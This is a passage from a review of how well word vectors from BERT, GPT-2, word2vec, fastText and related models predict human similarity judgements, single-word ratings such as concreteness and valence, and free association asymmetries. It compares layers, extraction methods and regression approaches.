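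Liu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2, whose accuracy peaked in layer 11, or in layer 8 when the sentence was repeated, and then declined, while BERT large did best in layer 22 of 24. When they instead used the vector of the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence, Llama 2's accuracy rose steadily through the layers, which fits the idea that its upper layers hold information about the next word. The prompt works for the same reason. It ends with a colon, after which the model should write what the word means. The vector at that colon, in layer 21, gave the best score, ahead of BERT. So Llama 2 had enough information to do the task, but much of it was not in the target word's vector.

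*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering ten models and 58 properties of English words, such as how pleasant a word is or at what age people learn it. Five of the models are encoders, which use context on both sides of a word (BERT large, RoBERTa large and three newer ones), and five are decoders, which use only the context to its left (including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B). For every layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a ridge regression to predict the human values for each property from the word vectors, using 4,000 words at a time. They then subtracted the score of the same regression on shuffled values, to remove what it can achieve without any real information.

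The last layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the decoders, only 0.9% of the best layers were in the top fifth of the network, compared with 7.4% in the encoders. The loss from using the top fifth was also slightly larger in the decoders (0.07 against 0.054). This agrees with the results for Llama 2, but individual models differed more than the two groups did. RoBERTa large performed almost equally well across a broad range of layers, while Qwen3-32B had a sharp peak in the middle, and some decoders performed as evenly across layers as the encoders.

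How the vectors were extracted mattered as much as which model they came from. Vectors from words in context did better than vectors from words fed in alone for all 58 properties, by a median of 0.112. Averaging over 50 sentences worked best, but the single question "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the word did nearly as well with far less computation.

The study cannot show whether encoders are better than decoders of the same size, because the decoders have 14 to 32 billion parameters and the encoders at most 570 million. The models also differ in the training they received after pretraining. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Skean and colleagues previously found that the training objective determines whether a model's best layers cluster in the middle or spread evenly. They used general benchmarks, not tests of word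 meaning.

Comparing BERT and GPT-2 by their last layers therefore puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues removed most of this disadvantage by choosing each model's best layer, but GPT-2 still fit human judgements less well than BERT. The fading of word meaning in the upper layers is thus at most part of the explanation.

### Split words

A vector averaged over several subword tokens may represent a word less well, but this can hardly matter for BERT on the English lists, because its tokeniser leaves both words whole in 96% of the pairs in SimLex-999 and 95% in WordSim-353 (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024, *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*). GPT-2 has a larger vocabulary than BERT, so its tokeniser probably splits few of these words too.

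To study split words, Garí Soler and colleagues needed a new list of word pairs, and took the similarities from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. For nouns with one sense, BERT's cosines correlated with WordNet at 0.49 when neither word was split, 0.41 when one was and 0.43 when both were. For nouns with several senses, splitting did not lower the correlation (0.38, 0.38 and 0.41). WordNet's similarities match human judgements only roughly, correlating at 0.55 with human ratings of the nouns in SimLex-999. The researchers did not test GPT-2.

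Split words might matter more in the German experiment, because Iaia and colleagues took their vectors from the input layer, where context cannot help. Garí Soler and colleagues found that split words did worst in BERT's early layers and caught up as later layers added context. GPT-2's distances also varied with the length and spelling of the nouns, as one would expect if the vectors were averages over pieces that similarly spelled words share. Splitting would explain GPT-2's last place only if its tokeniser split the nouns more often than BERT's did, or in worse places.

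GPT-2's tokeniser could also produce the same pattern, because it treats the space before a word as part of the token. This means *dog* in the middle of a sentence and *dog* at the start of a text are different entries in the table. A researcher who looks up a word without the space gets the less common entry, or several pieces if the bare word has no entry of its own. Tokenising every noun both with and without the space would quickly show how much this matters.

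### Training text and training objective

Bommasani and colleagues pooled word vectors over sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text but not of GPT-2's. This may have lowered GPT-2's scores, but probably not by much, because GPT-2 did well when *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* also averaged its vectors over Wikipedia.

Differences in training within one model family can change scores by as much as the gap between BERT and GPT-2. The 12-layer version of RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, scores 0.07 higher than BERT on SimVerb-3500, almost twice BERT's lead over GPT-2 on that list, and 0.04 lower on RG65.

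The effect of the objective is easier to isolate with ELECTRA, which has the same training text, architecture and vocabulary as BERT. ELECTRA learns to detect which tokens in a text are replacements, whereas BERT learns to fill gaps. The two models' best scores differed by at most 0.02 on each of the four parts of the list by Garí Soler and colleagues (nouns and verbs with one sense or several). The change of objective made little difference here, but both objectives use context on both sides, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of GPT-2's objective.

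A similar test for GPT-2 would need a masked and an autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same text. The Bavarian State Library's two German models nearly meet these conditions, and comparing them layer by layer using standardised vectors would show more about the two training objectives than any of the English comparisons.

### Whole sentences, where GPT-2 does better

GPT-2 predicts people's judgements of sentences better than BERT does. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences. Participants chose the sentence they were more likely to encounter in speech or writing, and said how confident they were. The researchers compared these choices with the probabilities given to the sentences by nine models, including GPT-2, BERT,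 RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

For random pairs of sentences from the web forum Reddit, the models predicted people's preferences equally well, because they nearly always gave the higher probability to the same sentence. Golan and colleagues therefore searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. In one such pair, BERT gave a much higher probability to "The extra a is the correct Sanskrit pronunciation" than to "Grow up and quit whining about minor inconveniences". GPT-2 gave the higher probability to the second sentence, which all ten people who saw the pair preferred.

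On these pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa, from which it did not differ significantly. The researchers also created pairs by replacing words in natural sentences until two models disagreed about them. On those, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predicted choices better than the rest, and only GPT-2 was not significantly below the noise ceiling. Over the whole experiment, GPT-2 was the best predictor, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT, and all of them fell short of the ceiling. When people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that a model rated at least as likely, they usually preferred the natural one, so every model did worse than chance.

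The experiment suits GPT-2 in one respect, because an autoregressive model gives the probability of a sentence directly and a masked model does not. Golan and colleagues had to estimate it for the masked models. They masked all eight words, filled them in one by one in random order, added up the log probabilities, and averaged the result over 100 orders. They acknowledge that this estimate may not be the best possible, but it matched human judgements much better than the usual alternative on sentence pairs they created to compare the two.

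Training text may also have contributed, since Reddit comments are probably closer to GPT-2's web pages than to BERT's books and encyclopaedia articles. Golan and colleagues did not control for this. Another reason they suggest for BERT's weaker result is that it also learned to judge whether one passage follows another, while GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA had only word-level objectives. RoBERTa, a masked model with BERT's architecture, came second, which supports this explanation.

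BERT's lead on word lists is compatible with GPT-2's lead on sentences because the sentence experiment compares the probabilities that models assign to text and uses no word vectors. GPT-2 can therefore predict which sentences people find likely even though the cosines between its word vectors follow human ratings less closely than BERT's do.

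## Predicting ratings of single words: concreteness, emotion and sensory qualities

People can also rate words one at a time, for example on how concrete *table* is or how pleasant *holiday* is. To test whether word vectors predict these ratings, researchers fit a regression from the vectors to the ratings. Static vectors do well. Predictions from word2vec correlate with pleasantness ratings at about 0.84, and German fastText vectors explain on average 67% of the variance in seven kinds of rating. Pooled BERT vectors usually beat word2vec at predicting how bright things are and how important their shape is, but often by a small margin, and the larger BERT isn't reliably better than the smaller one.

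### How regression finds what cosine misses

For a word with the vector (x₁, …, x_d), a linear regression predicts

rating = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

The penalty on large weights is usually λ(b₁² + … + b_d²), added to the squared errors on the training words. A common score on the held-out words is

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every word the average rating. Some studies report the correlation r between predictions and ratings instead. If the predictions are on the right scale, R² is close to r², so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of about 0.64.

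An invented example shows why word vectors can fail to predict ratings with cosine similarity but succeed with regression. The first position in each vector separates events from animals, and the second holds a little information about pleasantness.

| Word | Vector | Pleasantness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| funeral | (3, −0.5) | 2 |
| kitten | (−3, 0.5) | 8 |
| rat | (−3, −0.5) | 2 |
| party | (3, 0.5) | 8, but unknown to the model |

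The cosine between *party* and *funeral* is 0.95, and the cosine between *party* and *kitten* is −0.95. Predicting the pleasantness of *party* from its nearest neighbour, *funeral*, therefore gives 2. A regression fitted to the other three words has an intercept of a = 5 and weights of 0 for the first position and 6 for the second, so it predicts 5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8. The second position hardly affects the cosine because it accounts for less than 3% of the variation among the four vectors.

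The penalty on large weights partly brings the problem back, because a position with small values needs a large weight. If all four words are in the training set and λ is 1, the penalty lowers the weight on the second position from 6 to 3 and the prediction for *party* from 8 to 6.5. Dividing each position by its standard deviation beforehand reduces this effect, raising the prediction to 7.4. Studies that skip this step may underestimate how well the vectors predict properties that occupy little of the vector space.

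### Concreteness in word2vec

In real word vectors, properties like pleasantness are spread across many positions. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, correlated each of the 300 positions of Google's word2vec vectors with human ratings of 12,344 English words. Concreteness correlated reliably with 238 positions and valence (pleasantness) with 208. The strongest correlation, between concreteness and position 80, was only 0.39.

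The two researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which replaces the positions with new axes, ordered by how much of the variation they capture. After the rotation, concreteness correlated with 23 axes, down from 238 positions, and its correlation with the second axis was 0.64. *Rotor*, *compressor* and *duct* are at one end of that axis, and *cynical*, *pathetic* and *arrogant* are at the other. Valence correlated at 0.50 with the fifth axis. Capturing 95% of the variation took 254 of the 300 axes, so even the early axes probably each account for a small share and have little effect on cosines.

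Word frequency correlated at 0.42 with the first axis, which captures the most variation. This fits the experiment on forty German nouns, in which word2vec's distances, unlike people's choices, followed word frequency.

### From neighbours to regression: ratings of emotion

Early attempts to predict a word's ratings averaged the ratings of its nearest neighbours in the vector space, as measured by cosine similarity. *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks* describes a study of this kind by Bestgen and Vincze, who built their vectors from how words occur together in paragraphs. Their best estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence, 0.56 for arousal (how exciting a word is) and 0.60 for dominance (how much control it conveys).

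A word's neighbours in text predict its emotional ratings poorly because words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences. The method works much better with vectors built from free associations. In *Predicting Lexical Norms*, the average rating of a word's nearest neighbours in association data correlated with human ratings above 0.90 for valence and around 0.85 for arousal and dominance, in both Dutch and English. A correction for unreliable ratings raises these correlations somewhat, so they are not directly comparable with Bestgen and Vincze's.

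Predictions from word vectors improved when researchers used regression instead of the ratings of neighbouring words. Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud (2017) fitted linear regressions from the 300 dimensions of word2vec to ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness, then estimated these ratings for 78,286 English words. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, report that the estimates correlated with human ratings at about 0.8, and that the predictions also held for words not used in the fitting.

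Martínez and colleagues also compared several sets of estimates with three independent collections of human ratings. The estimates in the table below, except those based on similarity to rated words, come from models fitted to the ratings of Warriner and colleagues (2013), which cover almost 14,000 words. The table gives the estimates' correlations with the other two collections, by Scott and colleagues (2019) and by Mohammad (2018).

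| | Valence: Scott | Valence: Mohammad | Arousal: Scott | Arousal: Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Warriner's raters) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Similarity to rated words | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Regression from word2vec | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Transformer fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Arousal appears much harder to predict than valence mostly because people agree less about arousal. Ratings of arousal from two groups of people correlate at only 0.61, and the word2vec regression's predictions correlate at 0.56 with the same target ratings. The predictions correlate slightly better with Mohammad's ratings (0.71) than the human ratings used to train the regression do (0.68). This can happen because fitting 300 weights to thousands of words averages out much of the noise in the individual ratings.

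The fine-tuned transformer is the best text model on valence in this table, but its lead is hard to interpret. Its estimates correlate with Warriner's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.92 for arousal. These correlations are far higher than those between two groups of human raters, so the model must have memorised part of the noise in its training data. A model that had only memorised Warriner's ratings would score 0.92 on Scott's valence ratings, because both sets cover the same words. The transformer's 0.91 on Scott's ratings therefore doesn't show how well it would do on new words.

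Researchers also disagree about what predicted ratings are good for. Hollis and colleagues acknowledge a worry that the errors are not "psychologically inert", meaning that they may vary with other properties of the words. For example, if a regression rates common words as slightly too pleasant, a psychologist who uses its estimates to test whether people recognise pleasant words faster would find an effect of pleasantness that is partly an effect of frequency. A high correlation with human ratings does not rule this out, because even an r of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. Hollis and colleagues describe their own method as only a partial answer.

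### Norms for German and for languages with few ratings

The automatic German norms that Iaia and colleagues used to select their forty nouns come from a method between neighbour averaging and regression. Köper and Schulte im Walde score a word by its similarities to a list of typical words p, minus its similarities to a list of opposite words n. If similarity means cosine, and û is a vector u divided by its length, this can be rewritten as

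score(w) = ŵ · (Σ p̂ − Σ n̂)

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on w, so the method is a linear prediction with one fixed set of weights, like a regression. But these weights can only be sums and differences of word vectors, which leaves much less room for overfitting. For abstractness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.838 on the training words and 0.825 on the held-out words. The held-out correlations for valence (0.798), imageability (0.789) and arousal (0.784) were almost as high.

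Some individual scores show the kind of error that worries psychologists. On the valence (pleasantness) scale from 0 to 10, *Fitnessangebot* (fitness offer) scores 10, higher than *wunderbar* (wonderful) at 9.69. This is probably because *Fitnessangebot* mostly appears in advertising, surrounded by cheerful adjectives, and the vectors cannot separate the tone of the text from the pleasantness of the thing.

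For abstractness, Köper and Schulte im Walde had too few German ratings, so they added 3,266 rated English words, translated into German. This is the simplest way to transfer ratings between languages. Another is to fit a regression on English ratings and apply its weights to another language, such as Croatian. The researcher first learns a matrix M from known translations, so that if x is the vector of a Croatian word, Mx is close to the vector of its English translation. The predicted rating is a + b · Mx, with a and b from the English regression, and needs no Croatian ratings. Small languages have the most to gain from transferring ratings. *The Croatian psycholinguistic database* has ratings for 6,000 words, compared with about 40,000 for English and 30,000 for Dutch, and lists several studies that extended ratings of concreteness, imageability and emotion to other languages.

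Such a mapping probably works better with static vectors than with contextual ones, given that fastText beat BERT at word translation in tests by Vulić and colleagues. This evidence is indirect, because translation requires finding the exact word, while predicting a rating requires finding only the right region of the space.

van Paridon and Thompson (2020), in *subs2vec*, turned the method round and used it to evaluate vectors. They trained fastText on film and television subtitles in 55 languages, and tested the vectors by predicting published ratings in 13 of these languages, each with a regression of its own. Researchers can thus compare vectors in languages for which nobody has collected ratings of word pairs. Van Paridon and Thompson lower a model's score for every rated word that is missing from its vocabulary, which is stricter than the usual practice of leaving such words out. They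 also warn that predicted norms can contain artefacts, especially for properties that the vectors predict only weakly.

Researchers can now also ask a chat model to rate words directly. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*.

### Brightness and shape: word2vec against two BERTs

Sensory qualities are harder to predict from text because people learn them by looking and touching, and writers rarely mention, for example, that charcoal is dark. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which word vectors predicted social and causal properties better than sensory ones, with brightness among the worst predicted.

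Carter and colleagues compared word2vec with BERT base and BERT large on brightness and shape. For brightness, they used 42 nouns that earlier researchers had chosen to cover the whole range from *snow* to *charcoal*, and a general collection of 433 nouns, 274 of which form a concrete-only subset. Many words in the general collection, such as *advantage*, have no particular brightness. The shape ratings cover the same general collection and measure how relevant shape is to a word's meaning, not which shape the thing has.

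They produced BERT vectors in two ways. For the pooled vectors, they averaged a noun's vectors over about 250 sentences. For the prompted ones, they gave BERT a phrase such as *the color of charcoal* or *the shape of charcoal* and took the vector of the noun. They then trained a small neural network to predict the ratings and tested it on nouns it had not seen. The table gives R², here the squared correlation between predictions and ratings.

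| Vectors | Brightness, 42 chosen nouns | Brightness, concrete nouns | Brightness, all nouns | Shape, concrete nouns | Shape, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| BERT base, pooled | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BERT large, pooled | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| BERT base, prompted | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BERT large, prompted | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

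Pooled BERT vectors do as well as word2vec or better in every column except brightness of concrete nouns, where all the models fail. BERT's lead is large only for the 42 chosen nouns. With so few words, BERT base's correlation of 0.50 (R² = 0.25) has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap between BERT large and word2vec is too wide to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

The choice of test nouns matters more than the choice of model. BERT large explains 59% of the variance in brightness ratings for nouns that differ clearly in brightness, but none for a general collection of 274 concrete nouns. This is partly because most nouns in the general collection have ratings near the middle of the scale, which leaves little variance to explain.

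The prompts did not help, and they often made the predictions from BERT large worse. This surprised Carter and colleagues, because people who have just been thinking about shape respond differently to words for which shape matters. But the comparison puts the prompts at a disadvantage, because a prompted vector comes from one short phrase and a pooled vector from 250 sentences. Bommasani and colleagues found that the upper layers of BERT need the most averaging, and Carter and colleagues took all their vectors from the last layer. Using the same neutral phrase for every noun, such as *the word charcoal*, would show whether the worse predictions come from mentioning shape or from the lack of averaging.

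Using the last layer probably lowered all the BERT scores. Carter and colleagues justify this choice with earlier findings that higher layers represent meaning better, but the last layer was never the best in Tikhomirova and Wulff's regressions, which included BERT large.

### Dark paint and light charcoal

In a second experiment, Carter and colleagues predicted the brightness of phrases such as *dark paint*. The effect of an adjective depends on the noun. On a scale from 0 (brightest) to 1 (darkest), people rate *light paint* at 0.11 and *dark paint* at 0.87, but *light charcoal* at 0.57 and *dark charcoal* at 0.93. Contextual vectors should have an advantage here, because BERT can adjust a phrase's vector to the particular adjective and noun.

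Word2vec did better overall. Its R² was 0.62 for the *dark* phrases and 0.65 for the *light* ones, compared with 0.60 and 0.16 for BERT base given the phrase alone. Adding *the brightness of* before the phrase raised BERT base to 0.77 and 0.44, which is better than word2vec for *dark* but still worse for *light*. In all the models, as in human judgements, adjectives had the most effect on nouns of middling brightness.

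Carter and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to how the phrases entered the network. For word2vec, they placed the vectors of the adjective and the noun side by side, so the network could use each separately. For BERT, they used the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which blends the whole phrase into one vector. Placing BERT's vectors for the adjective and the noun side by side would have matched the word2vec setup more closely.

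The test is also easier than it looks, because every noun in a test phrase had already appeared in training with another adjective. The network could learn from the training phrases that *paint* is middling and *charcoal* is dark, so it needed the vectors mainly to recognise the noun. The baseline gave each whole phrase its own code and could not detect that *dark paint* and *light paint* share a noun, so its failure is weak evidence that word2vec's score depends on meaning. A baseline with separate codes for the noun and the adjective would show how much of the score does.

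### Text vectors against association vectors

*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* compares static vectors learned from text with vectors built from word associations. Volunteers gave the first three words that came to mind for each of 5,877 German cues. The researchers counted how often each response followed each cue, weighted the counts to favour informative responses over common ones, and compressed the table to 300 numbers per cue. These association vectors are based on fewer than 900,000 responses, orders of magnitude less data than fastText was trained on.

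The researchers used ridge regressions to predict ratings of valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness, imageability, potency and age of acquisition (the age at which people learn a word). They fitted the regressions on 80% of the rated words and tested them on the rest.

| | Average R² for ratings of single words | Range | Average correlation with ratings of word pairs (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
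| fastText | 0.67 | 0.50–0.82 | 0.49 |
| Association vectors | 0.60 | 0.40–0.76 | 0.73 |
| Both, side by side | 0.72 | 0.55–0.85 | – |

The association vectors are far ahead of fastText with cosine, but fastText is slightly ahead with regression. So fastText's vectors contain more information about word meaning than their cosines show. The task changes along with the method, though. The last column is about pairs of words and the others are about single words, and people may well judge relatedness by the associations that come to mind.

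FastText's lead comes mostly from concreteness and age of acquisition. Spelling may partly explain the lead on concreteness, because the word pieces that fastText uses include German endings such as *-heit* and *-keit*, which mark abstract nouns. Charbonnier and Wartena, in *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, likewise combined word vectors with features of word form and predicted concreteness with high accuracy on seven data sets. For age of acquisition, fastText may benefit from information about frequency, since people learn common words early. The association vectors contain less of this information, because *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* uses 55 participants for every cue, common or rare, and the weighting reduces the effect of frequent responses.

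Joining the two sets of vectors raises the average to 0.72, so each contains information that the other lacks. The researchers tested the contextual model BGE-M3 on word pairs, where it scored 0.52, but not on ratings of single words, so we don't know how well a contextual model would predict those ratings.

### Concreteness without fitting a regression

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) found information about concreteness in a transformer's vectors without training a regression on the ratings. They grouped the input-layer vectors of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary into 200 clusters by distance. For each cluster, they tested whether the human ratings differed more from the overall distribution than those in 100,000 random samples of the same size. Sixty clusters differed in this way for concreteness, 36 for age of acquisition and 27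 for valence. In one cluster of 340 rated words, including *horrible* and *disgusting*, 79% have a valence below 4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 18% of all the rated words.

So a transformer's stored vectors contain a good deal of information about single-word ratings before the model processes any context. This fits the forty-noun experiment, in which input-layer distances in both BERT models varied with concreteness.

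Wu and Bruch (2025), in *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*, predicted how concrete and easy to picture a word is from how vectors cluster around it. They reasoned that *beach* occurs in a limited range of contexts, while *thing* can occur almost anywhere. They converted millions of image captions into vectors with text embedding models, transformers that produce one vector for a whole text. For each word, they found the k nearest captions and calculated the share whose own nearest caption is also among the k. A share near 1 means a compact neighbourhood, which they expected for words that are concrete and easy to picture.

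With 12 million captions, this share correlated with ratings at up to 0.66 for imageability and 0.58 for concreteness. These scores are lower than those of regressions, but the method uses the ratings only to choose k. The correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.39 when 9 million general web passages replaced the captions. Information about concreteness is therefore easier to find in texts that describe visible scenes.

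### Correlated ratings, word frequency and wide vectors

A regression that predicts a rating may be relying on a different property that varies with it. Shape is a clear example because abstract words have no shape, so a model that only separates concrete nouns from abstract ones will predict the relevance of shape quite well. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, adding abstract nouns raised word2vec's R² for shape from 0.60 to 0.80. But its average squared error stayed at 0.02 while the variance of the ratings nearly tripled, so the predictions did not become more accurate. The R² of 0.60 for concrete nouns alone is better evidence that the vectors contain information about shape, though even concrete nouns differ in how concrete they are. Grindrod and Grindrod give the same warning about their clusters. The cluster of medical terms stood out for taboo ratings, even though it was not a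 cluster of swear words.

Frequency is a similar problem. It is the property that the first axis of word2vec follows most closely, and it also correlates with several ratings. In Wu and Bruch's captions, the number of times a word occurs correlated at 0.25 to 0.35 with concreteness and 0.23 to 0.34 with imageability. They attribute this to captions mentioning visible things more often, so the correlations would be lower in ordinary text. A fair test of what vectors add would compare them with a regression that uses only word frequency and length. Carter and colleagues used a weaker baseline, which gave each noun a unique code. Such a code can't predict anything about a new noun, so beating it shows that the network uses the vectors, but not that it uses their information about meaning.

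Wider vectors give a regression more weights, so it fits the training ratings more closely. With p random predictors and n words, an ordinary regression without a penalty explains on average p / (n − 1) of the variance in the training ratings by chance. For 800 training words, as in most of the German tests, that is 38% with 300 positions and 96% with the 768 positions of BERT base. On held-out words, random positions add only noise, so width by itself lowers the score. A penalty counters this, but its best strength depends on the number of words and positions. Van Paridon and Thompson used the same strength everywhere to keep their results comparable, which is reasonable for vectors that all have 300 positions but could distort a comparison between 300 and 1,024.

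Wu and Bruch's method, which fits no weights, did not do better with longer vectors. With 12 million captions, its correlation with imageability was 0.66 for vectors of 384 numbers, 0.58 for 768 and 0.56 for 1,024. Wu and Bruch attribute this to distances becoming more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The three vector sizes come from three models that also differ in size, and the model with the shortest vectors belongs to a different family, so vector length may not be the only cause.

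Unreliable ratings affect predictions from every kind of vector. Flor (2024), in *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors*, compared fourteen sets of vectors on three collections of concreteness ratings, and predictions from most sets correlated highly with the ratings. Removing the words on which raters disagreed improved the results only on the cleaned data, so it made the test easier without producing a model that rates words better in general.

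The evidence on whether a larger BERT predicts ratings better is mixed. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, pooled vectors from BERT large did much better than those from BERT base on the 42 nouns chosen for brightness, slightly better on shape for concrete nouns, no better on shape for all nouns, and worse on brightness for all nouns. With prompts, BERT large did far worse on shape (0.41 against 0.69 for concrete nouns). Carter and colleagues suggest that BERT large had too little training for its size. It is equally plausible that the last layer suits the larger model less well. Testing vectors from every layer of both models would check this.

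## Free association and semantic priming

Free association and semantic priming experiments, which are older than rating studies, record people's responses to words without asking for judgements. In free association, people give the first word that a cue brings to mind. In semantic priming, they recognise a word faster when a related one comes before it. BERT large predicts the direction of people's associations better than static vectors do, but the measure used also draws on word counts. Vectors from fastText trained on film subtitles predicted priming better than two newer OpenAI embedding models, but explained only a small part of the differences in priming between words.

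### What the two tasks measure

The main English collections of free associations are an Edinburgh thesaurus from 1973, the University of South Florida norms (5,019 cues and more than 6,000 participants) and the Small World of Words (over 12,000 cues). Many answers are related to the cue but not similar to it, such as *whiskers* and *bowl* for *cat*.

Priming experiments usually use one of two tasks. In lexical decision, participants press a key to show whether a string of letters is a real word. In naming, they read a word aloud. Neither task requires participants to judge how the word relates to the one before it, called the prime, so they have little reason to think about the relation. *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models* (Rojewska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, reviews the processes that could speed up the response. Activation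 may spread automatically from the prime to connected words in memory. Participants may also guess which word is coming, or check afterwards whether the two words fit together. Guessing and checking take time, so experimenters who want to study automatic activation show the second word within about 300 milliseconds of the first.

### From stork to baby and back

Many people answer *baby* when given the word *stork*, but few answer *stork* when given *baby*. The cosine of two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this difference. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky explained such asymmetries in terms of shared features. People find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, because the shared features make up a large part of what they know about North Korea and a small part of what they know about China.

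Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, replace the cosine with a conditional probability. For a static model in which the cue has the vector a and the answer has the vector b,

P(b | a) = exp(b · a / |a|) / Σ exp(x · a / |a|)

The sum runs over the vectors x of all words in the association data. The asymmetry of a pair is log P(b | a) − log P(a | b), which is positive if the answer b is more probable given the cue a than a is given b.

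Even if all vectors have the same length, the two probabilities can differ because the sum depends on the cue. Suppose that *stork* and *baby* have a cosine of 0.5, and that the only other words are *cot* and *bottle*, which both have a cosine of 0.9 with *baby* and 0.1 with *stork*. With vectors of length 1, and leaving out the cue itself, P(baby | stork) is 0.43 and P(stork | baby) is 0.25. The second is lower because *cot* and *bottle* are closer to *baby* than to *stork*, which makes the sum larger when *baby* is the cue.

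This formula needs one vector per word, so Zhang and colleagues used BERT's predictions instead of its vectors. They collected Wikipedia paragraphs that contain both words, hid b in each, and recorded the probability that BERT gave to b. They summed these probabilities and divided the total by the number of paragraphs that contain a. They then used Spearman correlation to compare each model's asymmetries with people's.

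| | Edinburgh (12,000 pairs) | Florida (8,000 pairs) | Small World of Words (30,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| word2vec, neighbour vector for the answer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| fastText | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| BERT base | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BERT large | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

BERT large is ahead on all three collections, but BERT base clearly beats GloVe only on the oldest, Edinburgh. Word2vec improves a good deal when skip-gram's neighbour vector represents the answer. On the largest group of pairs, the asymmetries in the human collections correlate with each other at only 0.59 to 0.68, and BERT large scores 0.50 to 0.55 on the same kind of pair. BERT large is therefore not far below the agreement between two groups of people, although the Edinburgh answers are decades older than the others.

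The measure gives BERT some help that has nothing to do with BERT. Write N(a) for the number of paragraphs that contain a, N(a, b) for those that contain both words, and m(b) for BERT's average probability for b in the latter. Then P(b | a) = m(b) × N(a, b) / N(a), and the asymmetry becomes

log (N(b) / N(a)) + log (m(b) / m(a))

The first term only compares how common the two words are in Wikipedia, and people tend to answer with words that are more common than the cue. The static models used only their vectors, with no such term. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline that uses the first term alone, so it is unclear how much of BERT's lead comes from counting paragraphs.

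Zhang and colleagues also compared four families of masked and related models on 7,300 pairs. They concluded that larger models generally do better, but the evidence for this is weak outside BERT. On the largest group of pairs, BERT's score rises from 0.33 to 0.41 with size, but RoBERTa's rises only from 0.41 to 0.42. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer to save parameters, gains 0.03 while growing twentyfold, and ELECTRA's score falls from 0.39 to 0.36.

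When the researchers turned BERT's probabilities into a similarity score, BERT base reached only 0.26 on MEN, against 0.79 for fastText. They took this as a sign that similarity ratings do not capture what BERT has learned. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities measure similarity poorly, since pooled vectors from the same model match similarity ratings well.

### BERT's neighbours and people's first answers

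In *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, Rodriguez and Merlo (2020) took each cue in the Florida norms and ranked the other words by their cosine with it, using the input-layer vectors of BERT base. People's most common answer was the cue's nearest neighbour for 13% of cues and among its five nearest for 62%. When they merged the forms of each word, such as *yell*, *yells* and *yelled*, these figures rose to 24% and 70%.

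People's less common answers rank much lower among BERT's neighbours of the cue. The fifth most common answer had a median rank of 230, or about 158 with merged forms. For *abdomen*, BERT ranks *stomach* first and *belly* fourth, but *muscle*, another human answer, comes 8,368th. An earlier topic model, which represents words by the subjects they occur in, found the first answer for only 10% of cues. Rodriguez and Merlo did not run fastText or word2vec on this test, so the results do not show whether BERT's neighbours are better than those of other static vectors.

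In *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*, Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2017) tested word2vec on the same norms with a different score. They turned each cue's 30 nearest neighbours into a probability distribution and measured its distance from the distribution of people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Random vectors scored 0.84, skip-gram 0.66 and CBOW 0.63. CBOW, the best static model they tested, covered only a quarter of the distance from random to perfect.

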